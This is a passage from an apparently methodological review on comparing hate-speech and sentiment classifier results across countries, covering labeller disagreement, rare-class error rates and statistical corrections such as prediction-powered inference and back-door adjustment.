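The same dependence complicates the finding that Tonneau and colleagues emphasise most. Across all their models, languages and countries, average precision was 40% on existing hate-speech datasets but only 9.4% on *HATEDAY*. They conclude that tests on existing datasets greatly overestimate how well classifiers work in practice. This is right for a platform, because most of the tweets it flagged would be mistakes. But hateful posts are much more common in most existing datasets than in random tweets, so average precision would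 fall on random tweets even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same.

To compare countries, researchers need each country's true and false positive rates at the same threshold. Tonneau and colleagues report average precision and precision-recall curves instead, but the labelled tweets are public, so other researchers can calculate the rates.

### How precise the error rates can be

If 0.2% of tweets are hateful, a random sample of 20,000 contains about 40 hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues report 31 for Kenya. They report 430 for India, which would be 2.2% of the sample and doesn't match their figure of 1.7%, so all the ratios above are approximate.

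If a classifier finds 20 out of 40 hateful tweets, its true positive rate is 50%, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. In India, with about 340 hateful tweets, the margin would be about 5 points. The false positive rate is much more precise because almost every tweet in the sample is harmless. A rate of 0.5% among 19,960 harmless tweets has a margin of about 0.1 points.

This imbalance has little effect on country averages when the class is rare. With the invented classifier above, the predicted share in Kenya would be 0.6%, and five out of every six flagged tweets would be false positives. An error of 15 percentage points in the true positive rate would change the predicted share by only 0.03 percentage points. Random samples therefore give a good measure of false positives, which are the main source of error in these averages. They are much worse at showing whether a classifier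 protects Kenyans from hate speech as well as it protects Indians.

Labelling more tweets would help, but it soon becomes impractical. A margin of error of 5 points requires nearly 400 hateful tweets, and finding that many in Kenya would mean labelling about 192,000 random tweets. That is almost all of the roughly 193,000 original tweets posted that day by users whom Tonneau and colleagues could place in Kenya.

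### Where the errors come from

The most common problem was offensive tweets that attacked no group, which made up an average of 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets per sample. In the American and Kenyan samples, they outnumbered hateful tweets among the very highest-scoring ones. Offensive tweets are also far more common than hateful ones overall. If one country's users swear more than another's, a hate-speech classifier may therefore report more hate there even when both countries have the same amount.

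Some of the high-scoring neutral tweets reported or criticised someone else's hate speech. Others would have been hateful with slightly different wording. A third group was mostly replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the tweet they answered.

Compared with hateful tweets overall, the ones that classifiers missed were more often about politics or gender and less often about religion or race. The labellers had also disagreed about them more often. The difference in topics could help explain why Perspective did so well in India, where 41% of hateful tweets attacked people, mostly Muslims, for their religion. In the United States, much of the hate was political, a kind that existing datasets rarely cover.

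Tonneau and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how closely the targets in existing datasets matched the real targets in each of their 12 samples. The match correlated with average precision at 0.76, while the number of labelled posts in those datasets did not correlate significantly with it (−0.47). They suggest, plausibly, that covering the right targets matters more than having more data. But 12 samples are few, and the true share of hate speech could account for part of the correlation. India has a good match, but it also has by far the most hate speech of the four countries, which would raise its average precision anyway.

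### A larger sample and a stricter rulebook

In their 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues expanded the data to 540,000 tweets from the same day. Each language and country now has 30,000 random tweets and 15,000 chosen in proportion to the likes, replies and shares they got in their first ten minutes. Only the random tweets can be used to estimate how common hate speech is.

The labelling rules changed too. The new labels follow Twitter's policy at the time, which protected groups defined by characteristics such as race, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation. The first rules had also counted attacks on political groups, such as calling Green party supporters vermin, as hateful. The lead researcher then checked every tweet that at least one labeller had marked as hateful.

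| Country | Hateful, first rulebook (%) | Hateful, Twitter's policy (%) | Best average precision, first rulebook (%) | Best average precision, Twitter's policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7 | 0.56 | 42.9 | 28 |
| United States | 0.5 | 0.17 | 12.3 | 7 |
| Nigeria | 0.3 | 0.17 | 30.9 | 5 |
| Kenya | 0.2 | 0.20 | 9.1 | 10 |

The percentages in the third column correspond to 167 hateful tweets in India, 52 in the United States, 51 in Nigeria and 59 in Kenya. The platform and day were the same under both rulebooks. India has the highest share under both, but it is more than eight times Kenya's under the first and less than three times Kenya's under the second. The American share is more than twice Kenya's under the first rulebook and slightly lower than Kenya's under the second, though this last difference could be chance.

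Leaving out political hate can't explain the whole drop. Religious hate alone made up about 0.7% of Indian tweets under the first rulebook (41% of 1.7%), which is more than all the hate speech found there under the second. The labellers or the lead researcher probably also applied a stricter test of what counts as an attack.

The Nigerian model scored much lower under the new rules. Its average precision was 30.9% in the first study. In the second it was at most 5%, the score of the best classifier for Nigeria, Perspective. Hate speech was rarer under the new rules, but by the precision formula this would lower the model's score only to about 20%. Tonneau and colleagues had warned that the first rulebook drew on the same definition and instructions as the model's training data. Much of the model's earlier success may therefore have come from this shared definition rather than from recognising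 hate speech in Nigerian tweets.

The best classifiers now do about 50 times better than chance in India and Kenya, 40 times better in the United States and 30 times better in Nigeria. These figures are much closer together than the earlier ones but have the same weaknesses.

Tonneau and colleagues base their main conclusions on languages and treat all the country results as a secondary check, because so few users gave a usable profile location. The labellers also agreed with each other less on tweets from some countries. Fleiss' kappa, which works much like Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64 for the United States and 0.63 for India, but 0.53 for Nigeria and 0.51 for Kenya. Some of the apparent errors on Kenyan tweets may therefore be mistakes by the labellers, as with the Serbian sentiment labels.

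The study also shows the value of collecting tweets quickly. The original collection captured each tweet about ten minutes after posting. Five months later, 19% of the hateful Indian tweets had disappeared, compared with 8% of the Nigerian ones. Across the four countries, hateful tweets disappeared more often than others, mainly because of India. A researcher who collected the same day's tweets in February 2023 would therefore have underestimated how much more hate speech there was in India.

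### GPT-5.1

Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI much more capable than the two they had used before. They gave it a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes-or-no answer on each tweet. It found a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged were labeled not hateful. They report these results only by language, so it is unclear whether its errors differ between countries such as India and Kenya.

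The model's instructions may have caused some of the false positives. They described hate speech as often including "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group", whereas the labellers' rules required a direct attack or a call for violence. The instructions also listed characteristics, such as age and disability, that aren't in the summary of the labellers' rules. Even a model that followed its instructions perfectly could therefore label tweets differently from the labellers. Other instructions or newer models might give better results.

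### When people from different countries label the same posts

A separate team labelled each country's tweets in the random samples, so some of the difference between countries may come from the labellers, as with the Swedish and Hungarian sentiment labels. The shared rulebook and the lead researcher's checks reduce this risk but don't remove it. The checks covered only tweets that someone had already marked as hateful, so they couldn't catch hate speech that a whole team had missed.

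To tell whether labels differ because of the labellers or because of the posts, researchers need people from different countries to label the same posts. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues recruited 1,061 people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 posts. Most come from an earlier, largely American dataset, and 600 come from Reddit and YouTube discussions in the other four countries. Five people from each country labelled every post, and the majority decided that country's label.

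The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Australian and British labels matched most often (83.7%), and Singaporean and South African labels least often (74.0%). Agreement would be much higher on random tweets. The researchers searched for terms that people use against particular groups, and chose the 600 new posts so that between 40% and 48% from each country looked hateful in a first check.

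Local knowledge can make labellers more or less likely to call a post hateful. One post used a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Australian, British and South African labellers called it hateful, but American and Singaporean labellers did not, perhaps because they didn't know the word. Another post complained that Malays act "holier than thou". Australian and British labellers called it hateful, but labellers in Singapore, where Malays are a large minority, did not.

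Two groups of five people would often disagree even if they all came from the same country. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly mixed the labellers from all five countries into random groups and measured how often those groups agreed. Pairs of countries agreed less often than the mixed groups, by 2.58 standard deviations on average. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. With 1,580 posts, one standard deviation can't be much more than one percentage point. The mixed groups must therefore have agreed on roughly 81% of posts, compared with 79% for pairs of countries, so most of the disagreement would remain even if nationality made no difference.

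Lee and colleagues found less agreement between labellers from countries that are further apart on a standard index of cultural distance (a correlation of −0.66 over ten pairs of countries). Recruitment may explain part of this pattern, because the Australian, British and South African labellers came from one online platform, the Americans from a second and the Singaporeans from a third. Singapore's labels differed most from the others, which could reflect Singaporean views or the kind of people who work on that platform.

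Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018), in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, reached a similar conclusion with many more countries. They collected 18,125 toxicity ratings of the same comments from online workers in 50 countries. The differences between countries were highly significant, but individual raters differed more than countries did.

Researchers still need to account for country, because averaging many people's labels evens out individual differences but not national ones. In an invented example, strictness varies with a standard deviation of 10 points among people within each country and 4 points among the national averages. The average of 100 labellers from one country would be off by about 1 point through chance, so the national differences would show clearly. The average of three would be off by about 6 points, more than the 4-point spread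 among national averages. Three Kenyans are therefore too few to represent what Kenyans consider hateful, although training them on a shared rulebook should reduce the variation.

Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019), in *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found that people agree more about comments at either end of the scale than about those in the middle. The choice of labellers therefore matters most for borderline posts.

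Researchers sometimes avoid disagreement between countries by removing contested posts. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), which tests how large language models detect hate speech when they play different characters, uses only the 365 CREHate posts labelled hateful in all five countries. This gives clear labels but leaves out the roughly 690 posts on which the countries disagreed. Bias towards one country's standard would be hardest to detect in the remaining posts. The 365 posts also can't be used to measure false positives, because none of them are harmless.

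### One rulebook or local judgement

The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a classifier is biased. In the next example, a classifier flags 120 of 1,000 posts from each of two invented countries, H and J. Under a common rulebook, 100 posts from each country are hateful, and the classifier flags 80 of those 100. People in H consider fewer than 100 of their country's posts hateful, and people in J consider more than 100 hateful.

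| | Common rulebook, both countries | Local judgement in H | Local judgement in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 100 | 60 | 140 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 80 | 54 | 100 |
| Other posts flagged | 40 | 66 | 20 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 90% | 71% |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 7.0% | 2.3% |

When the classifier's output is scored against the common rulebook, it performs the same on posts from both countries. When the same output is scored against local judgement, the classifier flags harmless posts from H three times as often as harmless posts from J and misses more of the hate in J.

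The main advantage of a common rulebook is that it makes the true shares of hateful posts comparable across countries. If annotators in each country used their own standards, a lower share in Singapore could mean that Singaporeans write less hate speech or that they tolerate more of it. A platform with one worldwide policy also needs labels based on that policy to measure how well its classifier enforces it.

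But the people who write the labelling rules may not know how people in other countries use a word. If the rules listed the short form of "Pakistani" as a slur, a classifier that flagged harmless tweets from Lahore that used it would get a perfect score. Local labellers would notice the mistake, provided the rules let them consider local usage.

Relying on local labellers has its own difficulty, because people within a country also disagree. Lee and colleagues found significant differences by race, gender and education as well as by country. A majority vote can hide the view of the group under attack. If most Indian labellers were Hindu, for example, the majority might accept posts that Muslim labellers would call hateful. The people who take part in such studies may also come mostly from privileged groups, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledged about their own Indian raters.

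The choice of country labels also affects which classifier looks best. Lee and colleagues tested several large language models on CREHate and found that their answers tended to match the American, British and Australian labels better than those from Singapore and South Africa. The posts were the same for every country, so only the labels could cause the difference. The models may have learned mainly from American, British and Australian writing, or the Singaporean and South African labels may be less consistent. Asking the models to judge posts from the viewpoint of a particular country did not reliably solve the problem.

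A common rulebook is better for comparing how much hate speech different countries produce, as long as people who know each country apply it. Nigerian judgement matters more when deciding whether a classifier wrongly removes ordinary posts in Nigeria. Researchers could calculate error rates against both standards by asking labellers to mark each post twice, once by the rulebook and once by their own judgement. If labellers from every country also marked some of the same posts, the results would show how much of the difference between countries in the share of posts labelled as hate speech comes from the labellers.

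## Statistical methods for separating bias from real differences

Researchers who know how often a classifier is wrong in each country can correct each country's average. Most analysts know less. They may have a few hundred labelled posts per country, only the posts' topics, or only the scores, and each situation allows a different method.

### Solving for the true share

The predicted share q depends on the true share p and the two error rates, so anyone who knows q and the rates can solve for p:

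p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the invented country B, the classifier labels 38.5% of posts negative, with a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.25. The formula gives 0.135 / 0.45 = 0.30, the correct share. With country A's rates of 0.80 and 0.10, it gives 0.285 / 0.70 = 0.407. This estimate is right for country C, which has the same rates as A, but almost 11 points too high for B. An analyst who applied error rates measured on American tweets to every country would make this mistake wherever the classifier works less well.

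Epidemiologists know the formula as the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applies it to Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. The correction lowered the estimated share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0% and of educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%. But the corrected educational share was 12.7% with one person's labels as the standard and 24.0% with the other's. The correction moves a country's figure towards what its labellers would have said, so a gap will remain between two countries whose labellers differ in strictness.

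The corrected share can also be very uncertain. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance when people have labelled m randomly chosen posts and the classifier has scored n others:

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (p × TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR(1 − FPR))/m] / (TPR − FPR)²

Scoring a million more posts would shrink only the first term. The division by TPR − FPR matters most, because a small difference between the two rates magnifies the errors. With 400 labelled posts, the margin of error is ±4.7 points in country A and ±9.6 points in country B. It would be ±49 points for a classifier with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45. By the rough estimate from the sentiment index of Chai and colleagues, TPR − FPR is only 0.16 for Portuguese, so a one-point error in the predicted share would become a six-point error in the corrected share.

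Correcting for classifier errors is harder when the class is rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that when about one case in a thousand is real, the corrected count is meaningless unless the false positive rate is almost zero. Hate speech is nearly as rare. In the earlier example of Kenya, a classifier that finds half of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others flags about 0.6% of all tweets. With 20,000 labelled tweets, the estimate of its false positive rate is uncertain by about 0.1 points. The corrected share of hateful tweets would be 0.4% if researchers took that rate to be 0.4%, but just below zero if they took it to be 0.6%. Counting the 40 or so hateful tweets among the 20,000 would give 0.2%, with a margin of error of 0.06 points.

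*Counting the Uncounted* avoids the problem by applying its correction only to the reports that a first screening picked out, 78% of which were real cases. It then adds an estimate of the cases the screening missed. Researchers could do the same with tweets that a hate-speech classifier flags, although they would still have to estimate how much hate speech is in the unflagged tweets.

### Using error rates from another place or time

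Because labels are expensive, researchers may measure a classifier's errors once and reuse the result elsewhere. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) shows that two common ways of doing this rest on different assumptions.

Using measurements from one country to correct the predicted share in another requires one of two assumptions. The first, used in the formula above, is that the classifier's error rates are the same in both countries. The second is that posts with the same predicted label are equally likely to be truly negative in both countries. In country A, 77.4% of the posts that the classifier labels negative really are negative, and so are 8.7% of the others. If those percentages also held in a country where the classifier labels 38.5% of posts negative, the true share there would be 0.385 × 0.774 + 0.615 × 0.087 ≈ 0.352.

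| What the analyst assumes | Estimated share | Gap from country A |
|---|---|---|
| No correction needed | 38.5% | 7.5 points |
| Same error rates as A | 40.7% | 10.7 points |
| Each output means the same as in A | 35.2% | 5.2 points |

The gap in the second row is twice the gap in the third, although both analysts have the same data. Wu and Resnick describe a general pattern in which assuming constant error rates amplifies differences in the classifier's output and can push estimates to 0% or 100%, while assuming that a given output means the same thing in each country shrinks those differences. Both methods would fail for Country B, because its true share is the same as A's.

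Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between the assumptions by asking whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A person's opinion of a product shapes the words of their review, so constant error rates are plausible even if more people like the product than before. When readers judge whether a review is helpful, the label depends on the text, which makes the second assumption more plausible. It can still fail if the same score covers different kinds of text in different samples.

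By this reasoning, emotion is closer to the first case and hate speech to the second. But the argument is more convincing when comparing two months in one country than when comparing two countries. Nigerians and Britons may express anger in different words, which would change the link from feeling to text, and their readers may disagree about what counts as hateful, which would change the link from text to label.

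Wu and Resnick asked online workers to label comments from August 2021, then used the results to correct Perspective API's scores for comments on news topics throughout 2022. They estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. The same method would also work for comparing countries, provided that people label posts from each country and repeat the labelling from time to time. With a better classifier, the estimates depend less on which assumption is right.

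### Correcting an average with a small labelled sample

Researchers who can label a few hundred random posts from each country don't need to estimate the two error rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a simpler correction. It takes the classifier's average over all the unlabelled posts and adds the average error in the labelled ones:

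estimate = average classifier label (unlabelled posts) + average of (human label − classifier label) (labelled posts)

Suppose the classifier labels 38.5% of a million posts from country B negative. People label 400 other posts from B, chosen at random, and find 128 (32%) negative. The classifier labels 162 (40.5%) of the same posts negative. It overestimates the negative share in the sample by 8.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the country is 38.5 − 8.5 = 30.0%.

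The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 32%. The classifier improves this estimate by showing that the sample probably contains too many negative posts. It labels 40.5% of the sample negative but only 38.5% of the country's other posts.

Even when the classifier is poor, the method's estimate is right on average and its margin of error is valid. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the labelled posts must not have influenced the classifier. If a developer has trained the classifier on the same 400 posts, its errors on them will be unusually small, so the correction will be too small.

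*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* also states that poor predictions merely fail to improve precision. For the original version of the method this is too generous, since a poor classifier can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight λ to give the classifier:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (classifier's share in the other posts − classifier's share in the sample)

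Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. The best value for country B is about 0.4, which gives 32 + 0.4 × (38.5 − 40.5) = 31.2%. The next table shows results from the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues for 400 labelled posts per country and a very large number of unlabelled ones.

| Method | Margin of error, country A (points) | Margin of error, country B (points) |
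|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Solving for the true share | 4.7 | 9.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| The same with the best λ | 3.2 | 4.1 |

Solving for the true share gives a worse estimate in both countries than ignoring the classifier. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a random labelled sample, this method is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the classifier makes no mistakes. It is mainly useful when the error rates come from a different set of posts.

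Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with language models as the classifiers and a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. Solving for the true share gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 points for the version with the best λ. In some tests, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true share. In all these tests, the labelled and unlabelled cases came from the same source. Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when a system moves to a new cultural or geographic setting, so a labelled sample from one country can't safely be used to correct results for another.

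The gap between A and B would have a margin of error of about 5.2 points, because both countries' errors contribute to it. If the corrected gap were near zero, that would show that the classifier causes some of the measured 7.5-point gap, but a real difference of up to about 5 points would still be possible. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,700 labelled posts per country. A research team could label that many for sentiment in three countries, but probably not in 164.

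### Labelling some posts more often than others

A random sample wastes most of its labels when a class is rare. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, which lets researchers label likely cases more often. They must know each post's chance of selection, π, and it can't be zero for any post. Every post then gets a corrected value:

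corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here Y is the human label (1 or 0), R is 1 if someone labelled the post and 0 otherwise, and g is a prediction of the human label. Egami and colleagues train a model to predict the label from the classifier's output and any other useful information. They split the data into groups and predict each group's labels with a model trained on the others, so that no post influences its own prediction.

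In an invented example, a classifier flags 10,000 of a country's million posts as hateful, and g is the classifier's answer. Researchers label 500 of the flagged posts (π = 0.05) and 500 of the other 990,000 (π ≈ 0.0005).

| Posts | Number | Corrected value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, not labelled | 9,500 | 1 | 9,500 |
| Flagged, hateful | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Flagged, not hateful | 350 | −19 | −6,650 |
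| Not flagged, not labelled | 989,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Not flagged, not hateful | 499 | 0 | 0 |
| Not flagged, hateful | 1 | 1,980 | 1,980 |

The total is 4,980, so the estimated share is about 0.5%, half the classifier's figure. Each labelled false alarm counts as −19 because it represents 20 flagged posts like it, so the value is meaningful only as part of the total.

The single hateful post among the unflagged ones contributes 40% of the total, and without it the estimate would have been 0.3%. The labels therefore measure false alarms well but missed hate speech badly, as with the random samples from Kenya. Researchers can reduce this problem by drawing more of the unflagged sample from posts with middling scores, where missed hate speech is more likely.

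Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets of about 500 labelled texts, pretending they had only 100 of the labels. The classifier was the language model Flan-UL2. The typical error is the root mean square error, which includes both bias and random variation.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy (%) | Intervals containing the true share, uncorrected (%) | The same, corrected (%) | Typical error, uncorrected (points) | Typical error, 100 labels alone (points) | Typical error, corrected (points) |
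|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6 | 0.6 | 96.2 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3 | 67.2 | 94.0 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9 | 17.4 | 94.1 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

After correction, the 95% intervals contain the true share nearly 95% of the time. The uncorrected misinformation figures are almost always wrong, even though the classifier is right more than three quarters of the time. For toxicity and hate speech, the correction is barely better than using the 100 labels alone. For emotion, the uncorrected shares are slightly closer to the truth on average, but an analyst would be too confident in them.

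An analyst can also use the corrected values in a regression with country and topic as explanatory variables. This could estimate the country gap among posts on the same topic and correct for classifier errors in one step. All the posts must be available before labelling starts. Egami and colleagues also point out that the quality of the result depends on the quality of the human labels.

### Splitting a gap by topic

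Knowing each post's topic lets an analyst compare like with like, even without sentiment labels. The usual technique is the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, named after a demographer and two economists. Economists use it to calculate how much of a wage gap comes from differences in, say, education. For two countries it divides the gap into a part due to the mix of topics and a part within topics:

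mix part = sum over topics of (difference in the topic's share of posts) × (average of the two countries' scores on it)

within part = sum over topics of (average of the topic's shares in the two countries) × (difference in score on it)

Here are two invented countries, M and N, with the share of posts that a classifier labels negative:

| | Share of posts, M | Share of posts, N | Labelled negative, M | Labelled negative, N |
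|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 70% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Politics | 30% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| All posts | 100% | 100% | 29% | 46% |

The gap is 17 points. The mix part is −0.30 × 0.225 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.0975, or about 9.8 points. The within part is 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.0725, or about 7.2 points. More than half of the gap arises because people in N write about politics twice as often as people in M. The split depends on which country's scores the analyst applies to the difference in topic mix. The mix part is 9.0 points with M's scores and 10.5 with N's.

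The mix part and the within part can each reflect bias or a real difference. Suppose N's government has just collapsed. People write about politics more because they are angry about it, so the topic mix is part of the mood that the analyst wants to measure, and adjusting for topic would remove much of that mood. Reweighting by age carries less of this risk, since political events don't change people's ages. The within part may come from classifier error, for example if the classifier misreads N's political slang.

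The decomposition is more useful when researchers have labels and apply it to errors instead of scores. In the earlier example of countries F and G, the classifier treated posts on the same topic alike, so the whole eight-point gap in false positive rates comes from the countries' different mixes of topics.

A looser version of this approach is common. *How People Respond to the COVID-19 Pandemic on Twitter* (Loh, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared fear, anger, happiness and sadness in 54 million tweets from the United States and India. It used a program to identify the tweets' topics, then used those topics to interpret the differences in emotion. This can suggest why a gap exists, but it doesn't show how much of the gap each topic accounts for.

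Other confounders are easier to measure than topic but may explain little. Shah and colleagues modelled the hourly share of negative English tweets in 100 cities around the world. The city alone explained 8.7% of the variation, and adding the hour, day, weather and proportion of replies and mentions raised this only to 9.3%. Adjusting for these added factors would leave most of the difference between cities, and what remains could come from mood, topic, dialect or the kinds of people who tweet.

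### Keeping the country out of the prediction

Confounding can also enter a classifier during training. Suppose a developer collects Nigerian tweets during a fuel crisis, when 70% are negative, and British tweets in a quiet month, when 30% are. The classifier may learn that "abeg", a Nigerian word for "please", signals negative sentiment. It will then score polite Nigerian tweets that use the word as too negative, even after the crisis ends.

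Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, deal with this by adapting back-door adjustment, a technique for estimating causes and effects. The developer gives the classifier both the text x and the confounder z during training. Here z is the country, so the model can attribute the higher share of negative tweets to Nigeria itself and not to "abeg". At prediction time, the classifier scores each post as if it came from each country in turn, then averages the results:

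score(x) = sum over countries z of P(class | x, z) × P(z)

P(z) is the share of training posts that come from country z. If half come from Nigeria and half from Britain, a new tweet that would score 0.60 as Nigerian and 0.40 as British gets a final score of 0.50 wherever it was posted, so the classifier can score new posts without location data.

In their main Twitter experiment, Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether 6,000 users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They chose the training and test users so that, for example, most men lived in Los Angeles in one set and in New York in the other. A strong version of the adjustment was about 20 points more accurate than an ordinary classifier when the two sets differed most, and at most about 2 points less accurate when they didn't differ. The adjustment moved the weights of words such as "makeup" and "bestie" close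 to zero, while words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight.

A second experiment is closer to a country comparison. Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Yelp reviews of businesses in Scotland and Wisconsin were positive, and treated both the place and the type of business as confounders. The adjustment improved F1 by up to 15% and never lowered it by more than 2%. But adjusting for the reviewer's gender instead of the place sometimes made the results slightly worse. Men and women wrote such similar reviews that the extra variable only added noise.

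The method also needs accurate information about the confounder. In the New York and Los Angeles data, the adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82 when every user's gender was labelled correctly, but deliberately adding errors to the labels removed much of this gain. Country labels based on profile locations also contain many errors. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applied the method to medical notes from several institutions. The adjustment made the results more stable, but adjusted word-based classifiers did better than unadjusted ones only when the balance shifted towards the institution with fewer notes in the training data.

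Landeiro and Culotta's version has a more basic limit for comparing countries, because it gives each word the same weight everywhere. The country only raises or lowers a post's score, so the classifier can't account for "bugger" being milder in New Zealand than elsewhere. The country term also absorbs any difference in how strictly people labelled the two countries' posts. This is useful if labelling habits caused the difference in scores, but the adjusted classifier may still be less accurate in one country than in the other.

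### Comparing each country with its own past

Without labeled tweets, researchers can't estimate the true share of a country's tweets that belong to a class, such as hate speech. Name-swap tests can show that a classifier is inconsistent, but not how far off a country's average score is. Researchers are left to compare scores only within each country.

If a country's average score equals a + b × mood, then the change between two dates is

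change in score = b × change in mood

The constant a disappears, as it does in Greyling and Rossouw's regressions, and with it every fixed difference between countries.

The factor b remains, so the same change in mood can still look smaller in Brazil than in Britain. Survey researchers similarly want b to be equal across countries when they compare changes or correlations ("metric invariance"), and want a to be equal as well when they compare averages ("scalar invariance").

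Some researchers divide each country's changes in score by that country's usual variation. If the same real change moves a classifier's scores twice as much in one country as in another, the usual variation is also twice as large there, so the division removes the difference. But the usual variation also includes chance, which affects daily averages more in countries with few tweets, so a real change there can look small after the division.

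*Tracking collective emotions in 16 countries during COVID-19* shows how much results can differ between levels and rescaled scores. It counted words for anxiety and for positive emotion in tweets about the pandemic over 120 days. By level, anxiety was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Mexico, and positive words were more common than anxious ones in every country. After rescaling, anxiety scored higher than positive emotion in all 16 countries in January and February 2020, and in most of them the order reversed in March. The rescaled result can't mean that people used more anxious words than positive ones. It is better evidence of when emotions changed than of which country was most anxious.

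Shah and colleagues estimated each city's usual sentiment from 81 days of tweets in 2017, then looked for unusual hours in the next 60 days. On 1 October, the day of Catalonia's independence vote, 60.9% of English tweets from Barcelona were negative, compared with an expected 23.8%. During riots after Kenya's election, the figure for Nairobi was 48.5%, compared with an expected 26.5%. American cities usually have more negative tweets than cities elsewhere. Without separate baselines, negative events in the United States seemed more important and those in Barcelona and Nairobi less so, while New York's Thanksgiving parade fell from second to eighth place in a ranking of unusual changes in positive sentiment.

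A region's own average sentiment can serve as a baseline. Arthur and Williams (2018), in *The Human Geography of Twitter*, studied 4.5 million tweets in which people in nine regions of England and Wales mentioned each other. They subtracted each region's average sentiment from its sentiment towards every region, because local vocabulary might lower some regions' scores. People tended to be more positive towards their own region than towards others. Researchers could compare countries in the same way, for example by measuring how much more negative each country's tweets about migration are than its other tweets.

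Both kinds of baseline assume that the classifier's error stays constant, over time or across subjects. This assumption is least likely to hold during major events, which researchers usually want to study. Suppose that 30% of country A's posts are negative both before and during an election. If the extra political posts raise the false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.16, the predicted share rises from 31.0% to 35.2%. The country seems to have become more negative, although only the subject of its posts has changed. Changes in who posts or who shares a location can have the same effect. Labelling a few hundred posts from before and during the event would reveal most such errors.

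### Five kinds of equivalence

Psychologists have tried to bring these problems into one framework. *Bridging Cultures in the Era of Big Data*, in the journal *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, lists five things that should be comparable before researchers compare social media posts across languages. They follow the order of a study:

- **Source:** people use the platform in similar ways and under similar rules. A country where Twitter is mostly for news differs from one where it is mostly for chatting with friends.
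- **Sample:** the users are similar in age, education and other characteristics, and represent their countries about equally well.
- **Input:** the texts contain similar kinds and amounts of information after cleaning. Deleting emojis could remove more of the feeling from one country's posts than from another's.
- **Psychological ground truth:** the labels or survey answers that the classifier learns from mean the same thing in each country.
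- **Model performance:** the classifier works equally well for each group.

The framework is a checklist, not a way to calculate a corrected gap. It is mainly useful for showing how little any one calculation covers. Reweighting addresses part of the second item. No formula can fix the fourth, because every correction relies on the labels being correct. Corrections based on human labels address the fifth, which requires equal true and false positive rates, not only equal accuracy.

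Comparison with a baseline is the only one of these statistical methods regularly used on tweets from different countries. Chai and colleagues, Imran and colleagues, and Greyling and Rossouw all published national scores without correcting them for measured error rates. The tests of label-based corrections used Facebook posts, comments on different platforms, votes on chatbot answers and standard research datasets. The data from Tonneau and colleagues contains randomly sampled, labelled tweets from four countries, which would allow the first such correction for hate speech.

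| Method | What it needs | What it can show | What it assumes | Used to compare countries' tweets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving for the true share | True and false positive rates for each country | Each country's true share | The rates fit the posts being corrected | Apparently not |
| Prediction-powered inference, design-based supervised learning | Labelled posts from each country, chosen with known probability | True shares and the gap between them, with margins of error | Labels are accurate and mean the same in each country | Apparently not |
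| Decomposition by topic | The topic of every post | How much of a gap goes with the topic mix | Topics are comparable, and topic isn't part of the difference of interest | Only loosely, as by Loh and colleagues |
| Back-door adjustment | Labelled training posts with known countries | Scores that depend less on clues to the country | Country labels are accurate, and words have the same weight everywhere | Apparently not |
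| Comparison with a baseline | Scores for each country over time or on several subjects | Changes within each country | The classifier's error stays constant | Yes |

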